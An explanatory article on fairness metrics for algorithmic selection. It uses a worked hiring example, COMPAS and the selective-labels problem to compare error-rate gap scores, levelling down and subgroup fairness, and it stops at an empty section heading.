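# Fairness losses for algorithmic selection: scoring and reducing error-rate gaps between groups

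## Group error rates in a hiring screen

Algorithmic selection uses a statistical model to decide, or help decide, who gets a job interview, a loan, a university place or release before trial. Any such model makes mistakes, and it can make them more often for one demographic group than for another. A fairness loss is a measure of this gap, added to the quantity that training minimises, so that training reduces the gap, with some loss of accuracy if necessary. The gap can be measured using several different error rates, and the choice of rate can change which group appears worse off.

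Hiring is a useful example because algorithmic screening is now common. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

### The parts of a screen

Bommasani and colleagues studied a hiring system from a vendor called pymetrics. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics built to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and appetite for risk. The record of how someone plays supplies the features, which are the model's inputs. The model uses them to compute a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off of 0.5 splits applicants into "recommend" and "do not recommend" (some clients see finer bands). The positive decision is to recommend someone or, more generally, to advance them to the next stage. A negative decision usually ends the application, because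 each position draws about 2,400 applications on average and a hiring manager is unlikely to look at the 41.8% that the models do not recommend.

An organisation with room for only *k* people can rank everyone by score and take the top *k*, rather than fix a cut-off in advance. The cut-off is then the score of the last person selected. In *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing models, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) treat this as the normal case in public policy, where money for interventions is short.

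The remaining part is the true outcome, or label, which is whether the applicant would do the job adequately. An applicant who would is qualified. The model is trained to predict this label, which requires past cases where the label is known. Pymetrics uses at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. These are rough stand-ins for qualified and unqualified applicants.

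The pymetrics data cover 4.2 million applications, with scores and recommendations for each, and the applicant's race in about 40% of cases. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. These are selection rates, which the four-fifths rule in US employment law compares. Calculating error rates also requires the true outcomes, but the data don't record whether the Black applicants whom the models did not recommend would have done the job well.

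### Two groups, one screen

Suppose someone knows the true outcome for each of 2,000 applicants, with 1,000 in Group A and 1,000 in Group B. The figures are invented and small enough to check by hand.

| | Group A: advanced | Group A: rejected | Group B: advanced | Group B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 400 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Unqualified | 100 | 400 | 60 | 690 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 210 | 790 |

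Each half of the table is a two-by-two grid of decision against true outcome. A false negative is a qualified applicant the screen rejects, and a false positive is an unqualified applicant it advances. All the standard measures are ratios of these cells.

| Measure | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 250/1,000 = 25% |
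| False-negative rate (FNR) | qualified and rejected ÷ qualified | 100/500 = 20% | 100/250 = 40% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | unqualified and advanced ÷ unqualified | 100/500 = 20% | 60/750 = 8% |
| Selection rate | advanced ÷ all applicants | 500/1,000 = 50% | 210/1,000 = 21% |
| Precision | qualified and advanced ÷ advanced | 400/500 = 80% | 150/210 = 71% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all applicants | 800/1,000 = 80% | 840/1,000 = 84% |

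For each applicant, *Y* = 1 means qualified, *Ŷ* = 1 means a positive decision, and *G* is the group. The false-negative rate of group *g* is Pr(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *g*), and its false-positive rate is Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *g*). The true-positive rate (TPR) is one minus the false-negative rate, so it is 80% in Group A and 60% in Group B.

The screen is more accurate for Group B than for Group A, even though it rejects qualified members of Group B twice as often. Auditors who compared only accuracy would therefore conclude that the screen slightly favours Group B. Accuracy equals the base rate times the true-positive rate, plus the unqualified share of the group times the rate at which the screen rejects unqualified people. For Group B, that gives 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.84. This figure is high because three quarters of the group are unqualified and the screen correctly rejects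 92% of them. A screen that rejected every applicant in Group B would still be 75% accurate. With Group B's error rates and Group A's base rate, accuracy would fall to 76%, below Group A's.

Counting the errors does not reveal the gap either, because the screen rejects 100 qualified people in each group. Those 100 come from 500 qualified applicants in Group A and 250 in Group B, so the false-negative rates are 20% and 40%. Dividing the same 100 people by everyone the screen rejected gives the false omission rate, which reverses the comparison. It is 100/500, or 20%, in Group A and 100/790, or 13%, in Group B. A rejected applicant is therefore more likely to have been qualified if they come from Group A, even though a qualified applicant is more likely to be rejected if they come from Group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the same distinction with false positives,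 noting that the share of people in jail who are innocent differs from the share of innocent people who are in jail. For a qualified person deciding whether to apply, the false-negative rate is the relevant figure.

The screen favors Group A on both error rates. It passes 80% of qualified applicants from Group A and 60% from Group B. Among unqualified applicants, it passes 20% from Group A and 8% from Group B.

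Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named two other criteria. Equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups, and equal opportunity requires only the false-negative rates to match. They objected to demographic parity because a perfect predictor can fail it. In the example, a screen that made no mistakes would advance 500 people from Group A and 250 from Group B. It would satisfy equalized odds, since all error rates would be zero, but miss demographic parity by 25 percentage points. They also pointed out that an employer can meet demographic parity by selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the selection rates match.

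### Who bears which error

In hiring, a false negative rejects an applicant who could have done the job, while a false positive leaves the employer paying for a wasted interview or a weak hire. Employers therefore have good reason to watch their false-positive rate. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (2019), for instance, models a firm that sets a ceiling on that rate and then tries to test candidates as little as possible.

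A false negative hurts the employer too, because it loses a good worker, but this loss is hard to see. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) notes that a firm can generally tell which of its hires turned out weak but cannot as easily identify the good candidates it rejected. From a legal perspective, *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) objects that firms often dismiss missed opportunities for minority candidates as a side effect of accurate prediction. An objective based on an employer's own experience will therefore tend to leave out the false-negative gap unless someone adds it deliberately.

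The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) separates "outcome fairness", which compares how often candidates in each group get the result they want, from "accuracy fairness", which compares how well the model predicts for each group and is closer to the decision maker's concerns. Outcome measures, including the difference in true-positive rates, are the most common in research on algorithmic hiring.

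In pre-trial detention, unlike in hiring, a "positive" decision counts against the person, because it flags a defendant as at high risk of reoffending. A false positive can put someone in a cell for no reason, while a false negative mainly harms other people, if a released defendant commits a new crime. Who is harmed by an error also depends on how the prediction is used, even when the predicted outcome is the same. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) observes that a false positive does much less harm when the flag leads to mentoring or help with finding work. *Case Study* (2020) describes such a programme, which used predictions of repeat misdemeanours to offer people social services. This kind of programme wrongs its false negatives, who might have benefited but were classified as not needing help. A bail court could use much the same prediction, but its concern would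 be false positives.

Saleiro and colleagues made this into a rule of thumb: to compare false positives across groups when a positive decision is punitive, and false negatives when it is assistive. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a framework for testing language models for bias, adopts the rule unchanged. For assistive decisions, the rule allows either the false-negative rate or the false omission rate, which have different denominators and, in the running example, are higher for different groups. The rule also favours the person being assessed, which is a value judgement, though an easy one to defend in hiring. On that view, the gap to penalise in the example is between 20% and 40%.

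### From test fairness to COMPAS

These definitions are older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers, and the tests that employers and colleges used immediately came under suspicion. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the next decade of research in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people who are equally likely to succeed at a job unequal chances of being hired. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for some group. Both definitions concern whether a given prediction means the same thing for everyone.

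Others started from what happens to the applicants. Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number selected, divided by the number who could succeed, should be equal across groups. The running example fails this test, with 500/500 = 1 for Group A and 210/250 = 0.84 for Group B. In *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole proposed that people who could succeed should have the same probability of selection whatever their group. She called this equal opportunity, more than forty years before Hardt, Price and Srebro used the same name for it. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered requiring both error rates to be equal across groups, which is equalized odds. Robert Linn had already described equal precision by then, without recommending it.

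Cole stated whose interests each definition served. She argued that selecting on the best prediction suits the institution, but that a group for which the test predicts poorly tends to face a higher cut-off, so the test's weakness puts that group's members at a disadvantage. Hardt and colleagues later made much the same argument for their own criteria, which shift the burden of poor prediction to the decision maker, who can collect better data.

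The research stopped suddenly after 1976. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, there were too many competing definitions and no agreed way to choose among them, and several researchers had concluded that the choice was a question of values that could not be settled with statistics.

In May 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a risk score that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the score mainly informed pretrial release decisions, and looked for new arrests over the next two years. They counted scores of 5 and above, on a scale of 1 to 10, as higher risk. The figures below, for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, follow from their published counts. A "positive"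 here is a defendant rated higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

Accuracy and precision are similar across the two groups, but one group has more false positives and the other has more false negatives. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had marked black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

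Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups, and that unequal error rates were to be expected when one group has more high scores than the other. It relied on precision and on calibration, which means that a given score implies the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that this was the judge's view and that a defendant would see it differently. Its answer also wrongly described the 45% as a share of the black defendants with higher-risk scores, when it is a share of the 1,795 who had no new arrest. Of the black defendants whom COMPAS marked as higher risk, 37% had no new arrest, compared with 41% of the white ones, so by that measure the score was slightly worse for white defendants.

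Some critics rejected ProPublica's investigation outright, and one rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, blamed faulty statistics. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year data. The basic pattern was not really in doubt, however. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had similar precision across groups at most cut-offs, but that its false positive and false negative rates differed between groups. Each side had described the same score correctly by its own measure. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recount how mathematicians soon proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both measures when base rates differ.

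Whether the base rates really differ is now disputed. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out that there are reliable figures for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest black defendants for the same conduct, or arrest more of them by mistake, the 51% and 39% figures partly reflect police behavior, and some of the flags that ProPublica and Northpointe both counted as correct were wrong.

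## Turning error-rate gaps into a score

Equalized odds and equal opportunity are exact conditions, which a screen either meets or fails. Equalized odds requires

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0.

The equation for *y* = 1 equalises the false-negative rates, and the one for *y* = 0 equalises the false-positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the first equation. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) lists the second on its own as "predictive equality".

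*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "disparate mistreatment" for any difference between groups in how often a classifier is wrong. It lists five rates to compare: the overall error rate, the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate, the false omission rate and the false discovery rate, which is the share of advanced applicants who are unqualified. In the running example, all five are 20% for Group A. For Group B they are 16%, 8%, 40%, 13% and 29%, in that order. The screen therefore shows disparate mistreatment on all five rates, but only the false-negative and false discovery rates are higher for Group B.

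Exact equality is too strict to be much use in practice. Group B has 250 qualified applicants, so a single decision changes its false-negative rate by 0.4 percentage points, and a gap that small fails the test just as a 40-point gap does. Zafar and colleagues therefore let the rates differ by up to a tolerance, ε. A disparity score also reports the size of the gap, so that an auditor can compare two screens and a training procedure can track whether the gap is shrinking.

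### Scores for two groups

The last three scores in this table combine the absolute gaps in the two error rates.

| Score | Calculation | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | Group B's rate − Group A's rate | FNR +0.20, FPR −0.12 |
| Absolute difference | the same, without the sign | FNR 0.20, FPR 0.12 |
| Ratio | Group B's rate ÷ Group A's rate | FNR 2.0, FPR 0.4 |
| Larger gap | max(FNR gap, FPR gap) | 0.20 |
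| Average gap | (FNR gap + FPR gap) ÷ 2 | 0.16 |
| Cost-weighted sum | *c* × FNR gap + (1 − *c*) × FPR gap | 0.18 if *c* = 0.75 |

The sign of a gap shows which group has the higher rate, which is useful for any one error rate. Adding signed gaps is a mistake, because they can cancel. Here +0.20 and −0.12 add up to 0.08, which is smaller than either gap, even though both gaps arise because the screen advances Group A more readily. Using true-positive rates instead of false-negative rates flips the first sign and makes the total −0.32, but gaps can still cancel in other cases. If a screen made both errors 20 points more often in Group B, the true-positive gap would be −0.20 and the false-positive gap +0.20, for a total of zero. Absolute differences can't cancel, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as standard for yes/no classification.

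Using ratios instead of differences can change which gap looks worse. The false-negative gap is larger in percentage points, at 20 against 12, but the false-positive gap is larger as a ratio, because Group A's false-positive rate is 2.5 times Group B's, while Group B's false-negative rate is only twice Group A's. Ratios can also be large when the rates themselves are low. False-negative rates of 0.2% and 1% differ by less than a point but have a ratio of 5. If one rate is zero, the ratio is zero or undefined.

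A ratio also does not show how high the rates are. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied one method of correcting a trained model in eight evaluations, using seven sources of data. On data from the lender Lending Club, a model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction brought this ratio to 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, twice the actual default rate. Part of the rise may come from the correction's different accuracy target. On farm loans, the ratio between two types of business moved from 0.65 to 1.04, close to parity, while the largest gap between any two types grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. These ratios compare how often the model flags people, but a ratio of error rates has the same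 weakness.

A single score for equalized odds has to combine the two gaps, and there is no agreed way to do this. In the running example, adding them gives 0.32, averaging them gives 0.16, and taking the larger gives 0.20. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

The average can hide one large gap. A screen with a false-negative gap of 32 points and no false-positive gap has the same average, 0.16, as the screen in the example. Using the larger gap as the score avoids this, but then the score doesn't reflect changes in the smaller one. In the example, the false-positive gap could grow from 12 points to 19 and the score would stay at 0.20.

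A weighted sum makes explicit how much each gap counts. Setting *c* to 0.75 makes a point of false-negative gap count three times as much as a point of false-positive gap. Setting it to 1 counts only the false-negative gap (equal opportunity), and setting it to 0 counts only the false-positive gap. However, the weights apply to rates, which are calculated over different numbers of people. If Group B had Group A's error rates, the screen would advance 50 more qualified and 90 more unqualified applicants from Group B, so the 12-point false-positive gap affects more people than the false-negative gap.

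### More than two groups

The pymetrics data cover four racial groups, and many audits cover more. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected the formulas that researchers and software toolkits use to summarise a rate across many groups. Two of the main ones are:

- the range, max FNR − min FNR, where the maximum and minimum are taken over all groups;
- the mean deviation, (1/*K*) Σ |FNR*ₖ* − average FNR|, where *K* is the number of groups and the average counts every group equally.

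A third option is to report the worst group's rate, max FNR. Suppose we add a Group C to the running example, keeping Group A at 20% and Group B at 40%. The table gives all three scores for three possible false-negative rates in Group C.

| Group C's FNR | Range | Mean deviation | Worst group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 points | 8.9 points | 40% |
| 30% | 20 points | 6.7 points | 40% |
| 40% | 20 points | 8.9 points | 40% |

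The range and the worst group's rate are the same in every row, so helping Group C improves neither. The mean deviation changes, but it is the same in the first and last rows, even though the screen rejects 40% of qualified applicants in one of the three groups in the first row and in two of them in the last.

The range also depends entirely on the two most extreme groups, however small they are. Narla's COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's equalized-odds gap was 1.000, the highest possible, but fell to 0.296 when those two groups were excluded. *AgentFairBench* (2026) proves that the range tends to grow as groups are added, even when there is no true difference between them. Lum and colleagues show that the other common scores are also too high in small samples.

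The mean deviation has a close relative in the joint loss that Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, proposed. They train several candidate classifiers for each group separately, then choose the combination with the lowest joint loss. Writing *w* for the weight on disparity, the version for false negatives is

joint loss = (1 − *w*) × (share of all decisions that are wrong) + *w* × Σ |FNR*ₖ* − average FNR|.

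In the running example, 360 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong, an error rate of 0.18. The average false-negative rate is 0.30 and each group's rate is 0.10 away from it, so the second sum is 0.20. With two groups, this sum always equals the absolute gap between their rates. If *w* is 0.5, the joint loss is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. Under this loss, the penalty for rejecting an applicant depends on how the screen treats everyone else, whereas an ordinary loss adds up a separate penalty for each applicant.

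### Levelling down

A gap score is the same whether the gap closes because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. Suppose the screen rejects a qualified Group A applicant it had advanced and instead advances an unqualified one from the same group. It still advances 500 people from Group A but makes two more mistakes, which raises the share of wrong decisions by 0.001. Group A's false-negative rate rises to 20.2%, which narrows the gap by 0.002, so with *w* at 0.5 the joint loss falls. After 100 such swaps, both groups have a false-negative rate of 40%, and the joint loss has fallen from 0.19 to 0.14. Nobody in Group B is better off, and the share of all decisions that are wrong has risen from 18% to 28%.

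Training would not necessarily produce this result. If the features identified Group B's qualified applicants well, advancing more of them would lower the loss further. The risk is greatest when the features do little to distinguish qualified from unqualified applicants in Group B, because worsening the results for Group A is then the easiest way to close the gap.

Dwork and colleagues worked out when this happens for a simpler loss. With ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ as the error rates of two groups, they showed that

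(1 − *w*)(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + *w*|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| = 2*w* × max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) + (1 − 2*w*)(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂).

If *w* is above 0.5, the last term has a negative coefficient, so adding errors to the better-off group lowers the loss. At exactly 0.5, that term disappears and only the worst group's error rate is left. They compare a high weight to a teacher who cannot raise a weaker group of students to the level of a stronger one within a semester, so deliberately misteaches the stronger group. They conclude that a gap may measure unfairness well and still be a bad thing to minimise. They allow one exception, for settings where equality is the main requirement and a lottery would be better than any inequity.

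*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* calls this levelling down, and objects only to losses that do not help the disadvantaged group. It proposes minimum rates instead of equal ones. For example, an employer could require the screen to advance at least 75% of qualified applicants in every group. Group A already meets this minimum at 80%, but Group B's rate would have to rise from 60%. Making Group A worse off would not help the employer meet the requirement.

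Levelling down also occurs outside simulations. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusted its ad delivery to make the audience for certain ads more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences that the settlement measures. But it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities, and nothing in the settlement's measures prevented this.

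It is harder to say how much of the loss to privileged groups is avoidable. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applied eight bias-reduction methods to 32 tasks. Across the 256 results, smaller gaps tended to go with lower selection and true-positive rates for the privileged group and higher ones for the other group. We can't tell from correlations whether this is levelling down or a transfer from one group to the other.

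Minimising the worst-off group's error rate removes the incentive to harm the other groups. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares this approach, which it calls Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, with minimising the gap. If acceptance never leaves an applicant worse off than rejection, putting more weight on the Rawlsian score never lowers any group's acceptance rate, while putting more weight on a gap score can lower the advantaged group's rate.

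The drawback of scoring only the worst group's false-negative rate is that differences among the other groups no longer count. If the worst rate is 40%, the score is the same whether the other groups are at 39% or 5%. The score also needs an accuracy term, because a screen that advanced everyone would have no false negatives.

### The accuracy gap

Comparing accuracy gives a smaller gap in the opposite direction, 4 points in Group B's favour. A loss called Group Accuracy Parity is designed to close gaps of this kind. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025), in *Fairly Accurate*, give the two-group version as

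overall error + λ × (CE₁ − CE₀)²,

where CE is each group's cross-entropy, a smooth stand-in for its error rate, and λ is the penalty weight. For more groups, they add up the squared differences over every pair. They say that comparing each group with an average can mask gaps between particular groups. That is only partly true of absolute deviations, whose sum is zero only when every group matches, although a 20-point gap between two groups may appear as two deviations of 10.

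Their task is to detect which groups a social media post is about. Mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse, so it makes sense to count all errors equally. They note that accuracy parity is usually considered a poor criterion for allocating goods, because it doesn't account for the different amounts of harm the two kinds of error do.

In the hiring example, one way to close the 4-point accuracy gap is to reject another 40 qualified applicants from Group B. Both groups would then have 80% accuracy, but Group B's false-negative rate would rise from 40% to 56%. Groups can therefore have equal accuracy even when they face different kinds of errors.

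Accuracy parity also conflicts with equalized odds. If both groups had a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 8%, the screen would satisfy equalized odds but be 86% accurate for Group A and 89% for Group B. The two accuracies would be equal only if the groups had the same base rate or if the false-negative and false-positive rates were equal.

### Combinations of groups

So far each applicant has belonged to one group, but everyone has a sex, a race and an age. A screen can be fair by sex and by race and still be very unfair to one combination of the two. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example in which a classifier accepts all black men, all white women and nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women or white men.

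Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose the employer in the running example adjusts the screen until the false-negative rate is 30% in both groups, then checks that it is also 30% for men and for women. The table shows how many qualified applicants the screen could still reject in each combination of group and sex.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 of 250 (18%) | 105 of 250 (42%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
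| Group B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 75 of 250 (30%) |
| Total | 105 of 350 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 225 of 750 (30%) |

None of the totals shows a gap, but the screen rejects qualified Group B men six times as often as qualified Group B women. In practice, too, common methods that achieve fairness on each attribute separately often leave large gaps for combinations of attributes, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

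The obvious remedy is to score every combination, but with *d* yes/no attributes there are 2*ᵈ* of them, and many will contain hardly anyone. Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply each subgroup's gap by its size. They define the score for false positives, and the version for false negatives is

(share of all applicants who are qualified members of the subgroup) × |subgroup's FNR − overall FNR|.

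A subgroup's score is its share of applicants multiplied by the gap between its rejection rate and the overall rate. A screen passes if every subgroup's score is below a chosen limit. Qualified men in Group B make up 5% of the 2,000 applicants and their rate is 30 points above the overall rate, so their score is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. Women in Group A also score 0.015, because they are 12.5% of applicants and their rate is 12 points above. In both cases the screen rejects 30 more people than it would at the overall rate, which is 1.5% of all applicants. The score measures how many people a gap affects but not how much worse each person's odds are, so a screen can pass even if a small subgroup faces very bad odds.

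The definition of a subgroup also needs a limit. Kearns and colleagues point out that the people a classifier gets wrong form a subgroup with an error rate of 100%, so no imperfect classifier could be fair to every possible subgroup. They consider only subgroups that a simple rule can describe using protected attributes. Even then, finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, though they found that ordinary learning methods did it well enough on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

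### How often the scores disagree

Two auditors who use different scores could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tried to measure how much fairness measures disagree in face recognition. Two models, FaceNet and ArcFace, judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Alsayed divided the people into four groups and compared the groups' false-positive rates, false-negative rates and accuracy at a range of cut-offs. Alsayed then combined the differences between these measures, both in their rescaled values and in how they ranked the groups, into a "Fairness Disagreement Index", where zero means perfect agreement. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for FaceNet and between 0.99 and 1.05 for ArcFace, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

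These numbers are weak evidence. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by a demographic trait. In the one table that gives results for each group, all three measures rank the groups in the same order, from A–F (best) to S–Z (worst). The problem may be in the index, because high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad, but the published formula reverses neither scale. The formula gives 0.91 for that table as published and 0.02 if accuracy is reversed.

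The study is more convincing on the cut-off. As the cut-off rises, the models accept fewer pairs as matches, and the gap in false-positive rates approaches zero while the gap in false-negative rates approaches one. An auditor who looked only at false positives would approve a model whose false-negative rates differ greatly between groups.

On real groupings, the scores agree more often. Narla reports the gaps in selection rates and error rates for 21 combinations of model and evaluation. Before any correction, the two gaps fall on the same side of 0.1, a common threshold in research, in all 21. *Software Fairness Dilemma* also found that changes in three gap scores were positively correlated. The gaps can still differ greatly in size. Narla's model for predicting who will pass the bar exam has a selection-rate gap of 0.35 and an error-rate gap of 0.53, while a farm-loan model has gaps of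 0.009 and 0.073. Two auditors using different scores would probably agree that the first model has a problem, but they could easily disagree about how much accuracy to give up to fix it.

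## Estimating error rates when outcomes are missing, biased or few

The figures for the 2,000 applicants depend on knowing each person's true outcome, but real employers learn this only about the people they hire. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this difficulty its name. It also affects lenders, who see repayments only on the loans they make, and courts, which see new offences only by the defendants they release.

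Precision can still be measured because it depends only on the applicants whom the screen advanced. An employer that hired all 710 of them could calculate precision of 80% for Group A and 71% for Group B. The false-negative rate also depends on the 100 qualified people whom the screen rejected in each group. An employer that calculated this rate from the advanced applicants alone would get zero for both groups, because none of them was rejected. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap measured this way is always zero, so every screen would pass the audit.

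Selective labels also change what a model learns. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on past hires estimates how likely someone is to be qualified given that a recruiter chose them. The employer then uses the model on all applicants.

Employers may have little reason to find out how rejected applicants would have performed. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that when good applicants outnumber places, an employer loses almost nothing by rejecting many of them. If the employer has better information about men than about women, it can keep false positives low by rejecting more women, which harms the many who would have done well.

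### Recovering the missing outcomes

The employer knows that 150 of the Group B applicants it advanced are qualified. If it also knew the group's base rate, 25%, it could infer that 250 of its 1,000 applicants are qualified and that the false-negative rate is 1 − 150/250, or 40%. Most remedies estimate this base rate.

The most reliable method is to admit some rejected applicants at random. If the employer admitted one in ten, it would take 50 people from Group A and 79 from Group B, and could expect about 10 in each group to be qualified. Multiplying by ten gives the missing 100 in each group. The method assumes only that the choice is random and that the employer judges these people as it judges everyone else. But it is expensive, because about 109 of the 129 would be unqualified, and it is imprecise. The sample of 79 could easily contain from 5 to 15 qualified people, which would put Group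 B's estimated false-negative rate between 25% and 50%.

An employer can also choose whom to try out based on how much it would learn from them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé screen that does this, using data from a Fortune 500 firm. When two applicants have the same predicted chance of being hired after an interview, the algorithm ranks higher the one whose prediction is less certain. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of those the firm's recruiters interviewed. An ordinary predictive model would have cut this to 4.2%, and the exploring model would have raised it to 24.3%. They estimate that the firm would have hired 27% of the exploring model's picks, against 32% of the ordinary model's and 10% of the recruiters'. Exploration reveals outcomes for some people whom an ordinary model would reject, but they are not a random sample, so the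 employer can't simply apply their results to everyone that model would reject.

Those hiring rates are estimates because the firm had not interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated the rates by reweighting, which gives an interviewed applicant more weight if recruiters rarely interviewed similar people. This assumes that recruiters relied only on information in the data, which is plausible here because they saw little beyond the résumé and did not meet applicants before deciding. It would be less plausible if they had spoken to applicants first. Reweighting also needs at least a few outcomes for every kind of applicant, so if recruiters reject everyone without a degree, it can't estimate the hiring rate for that group.

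Differences between reviewers offer another way to estimate the base rate, the share of applicants who are qualified, if applications are assigned at random. Each reviewer's pile then contains about the same share of qualified people. Suppose one reviewer advances 21% of the Group B applicants in their pile, and 15% of all the Group B applicants in the pile are both advanced and found to be qualified. A more lenient reviewer advances 50%, and the second figure rises to 21%. A reviewer who advanced everyone would find that 25% were qualified, which is the base rate. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) call the bail-court equivalent of this reviewer a "supremely lenient" judge. No such judge exists, so they extrapolate from the New York City judges who release the most defendants. The same three economists had already used this approach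 in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020). They found that an algorithm would recommend release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, a gap that selective labels would otherwise hide.

Extrapolation is riskier in hiring than in bail decisions. Bail judges release most defendants, so the most lenient judge's release rate is already close to 100%, whereas a recruiter who advances half of all applicants is still far from advancing everyone. Reviewers may also differ in skill, not just leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide whether people were negligent. The judge who finds the most people liable, 59%, wrongly blames only 5% of the careful ones, while the judge who finds the fewest liable, 51%, wrongly blames 45% of them. Someone who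 assumed that the judges differed only in strictness would draw the wrong conclusions from their decisions. Arnold and colleagues' method avoids that assumption but requires judges who release nearly everyone.

Experts can instead re-rate the applications of rejected candidates. This works only if their ratings match how the candidates would have performed, which they won't if the experts share the original reviewers' prejudices. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes a cheaper method, which fills in some of the missing labels using cases where experts consistently make the same decision. Their agreement is good evidence if they have learned from results, but recruiters who never see how rejected applicants turn out can agree and still be wrong.

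A model can also predict the missing outcomes, but its errors then distort the gap. Suppose it recognises all 100 of the qualified people whom the screen rejected in Group A, but only 25 of the 100 in Group B. Group B would appear to have 175 qualified applicants and a false-negative rate of 25/175, or 14%, which is lower than Group A's 20%. Valdrighi and colleagues give the general relationship:

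measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − *r* × *e* ÷ *b*),

where *r* is the group's rejection rate, *e* is how far the model overestimates the qualified share of rejected applicants, and *b* is the group's base rate after the missing labels have been filled in. They warn that an algorithm trained to shrink the measured gap can exploit these errors and leave the true gap unchanged.

If none of these assumptions is acceptable, the employer can calculate bounds. Anywhere from none to all of the rejected applicants might be qualified, so Group A's false-negative rate is between 0% and 56%, and Group B's is between 0% and 84%. These ranges don't show which group is worse off. If the employer assumes that, in each group, rejected applicants are between 10% and 30% as likely to be qualified as advanced ones, Group A's rate is between 9% and 23%, and Group B's is between 27% and 53%. The gap is then between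 4 and 44 points, with Group B worse off throughout that range. Narrowing the bounds requires an assumption, but a critic can see it and try another.

### A gap that survives correction

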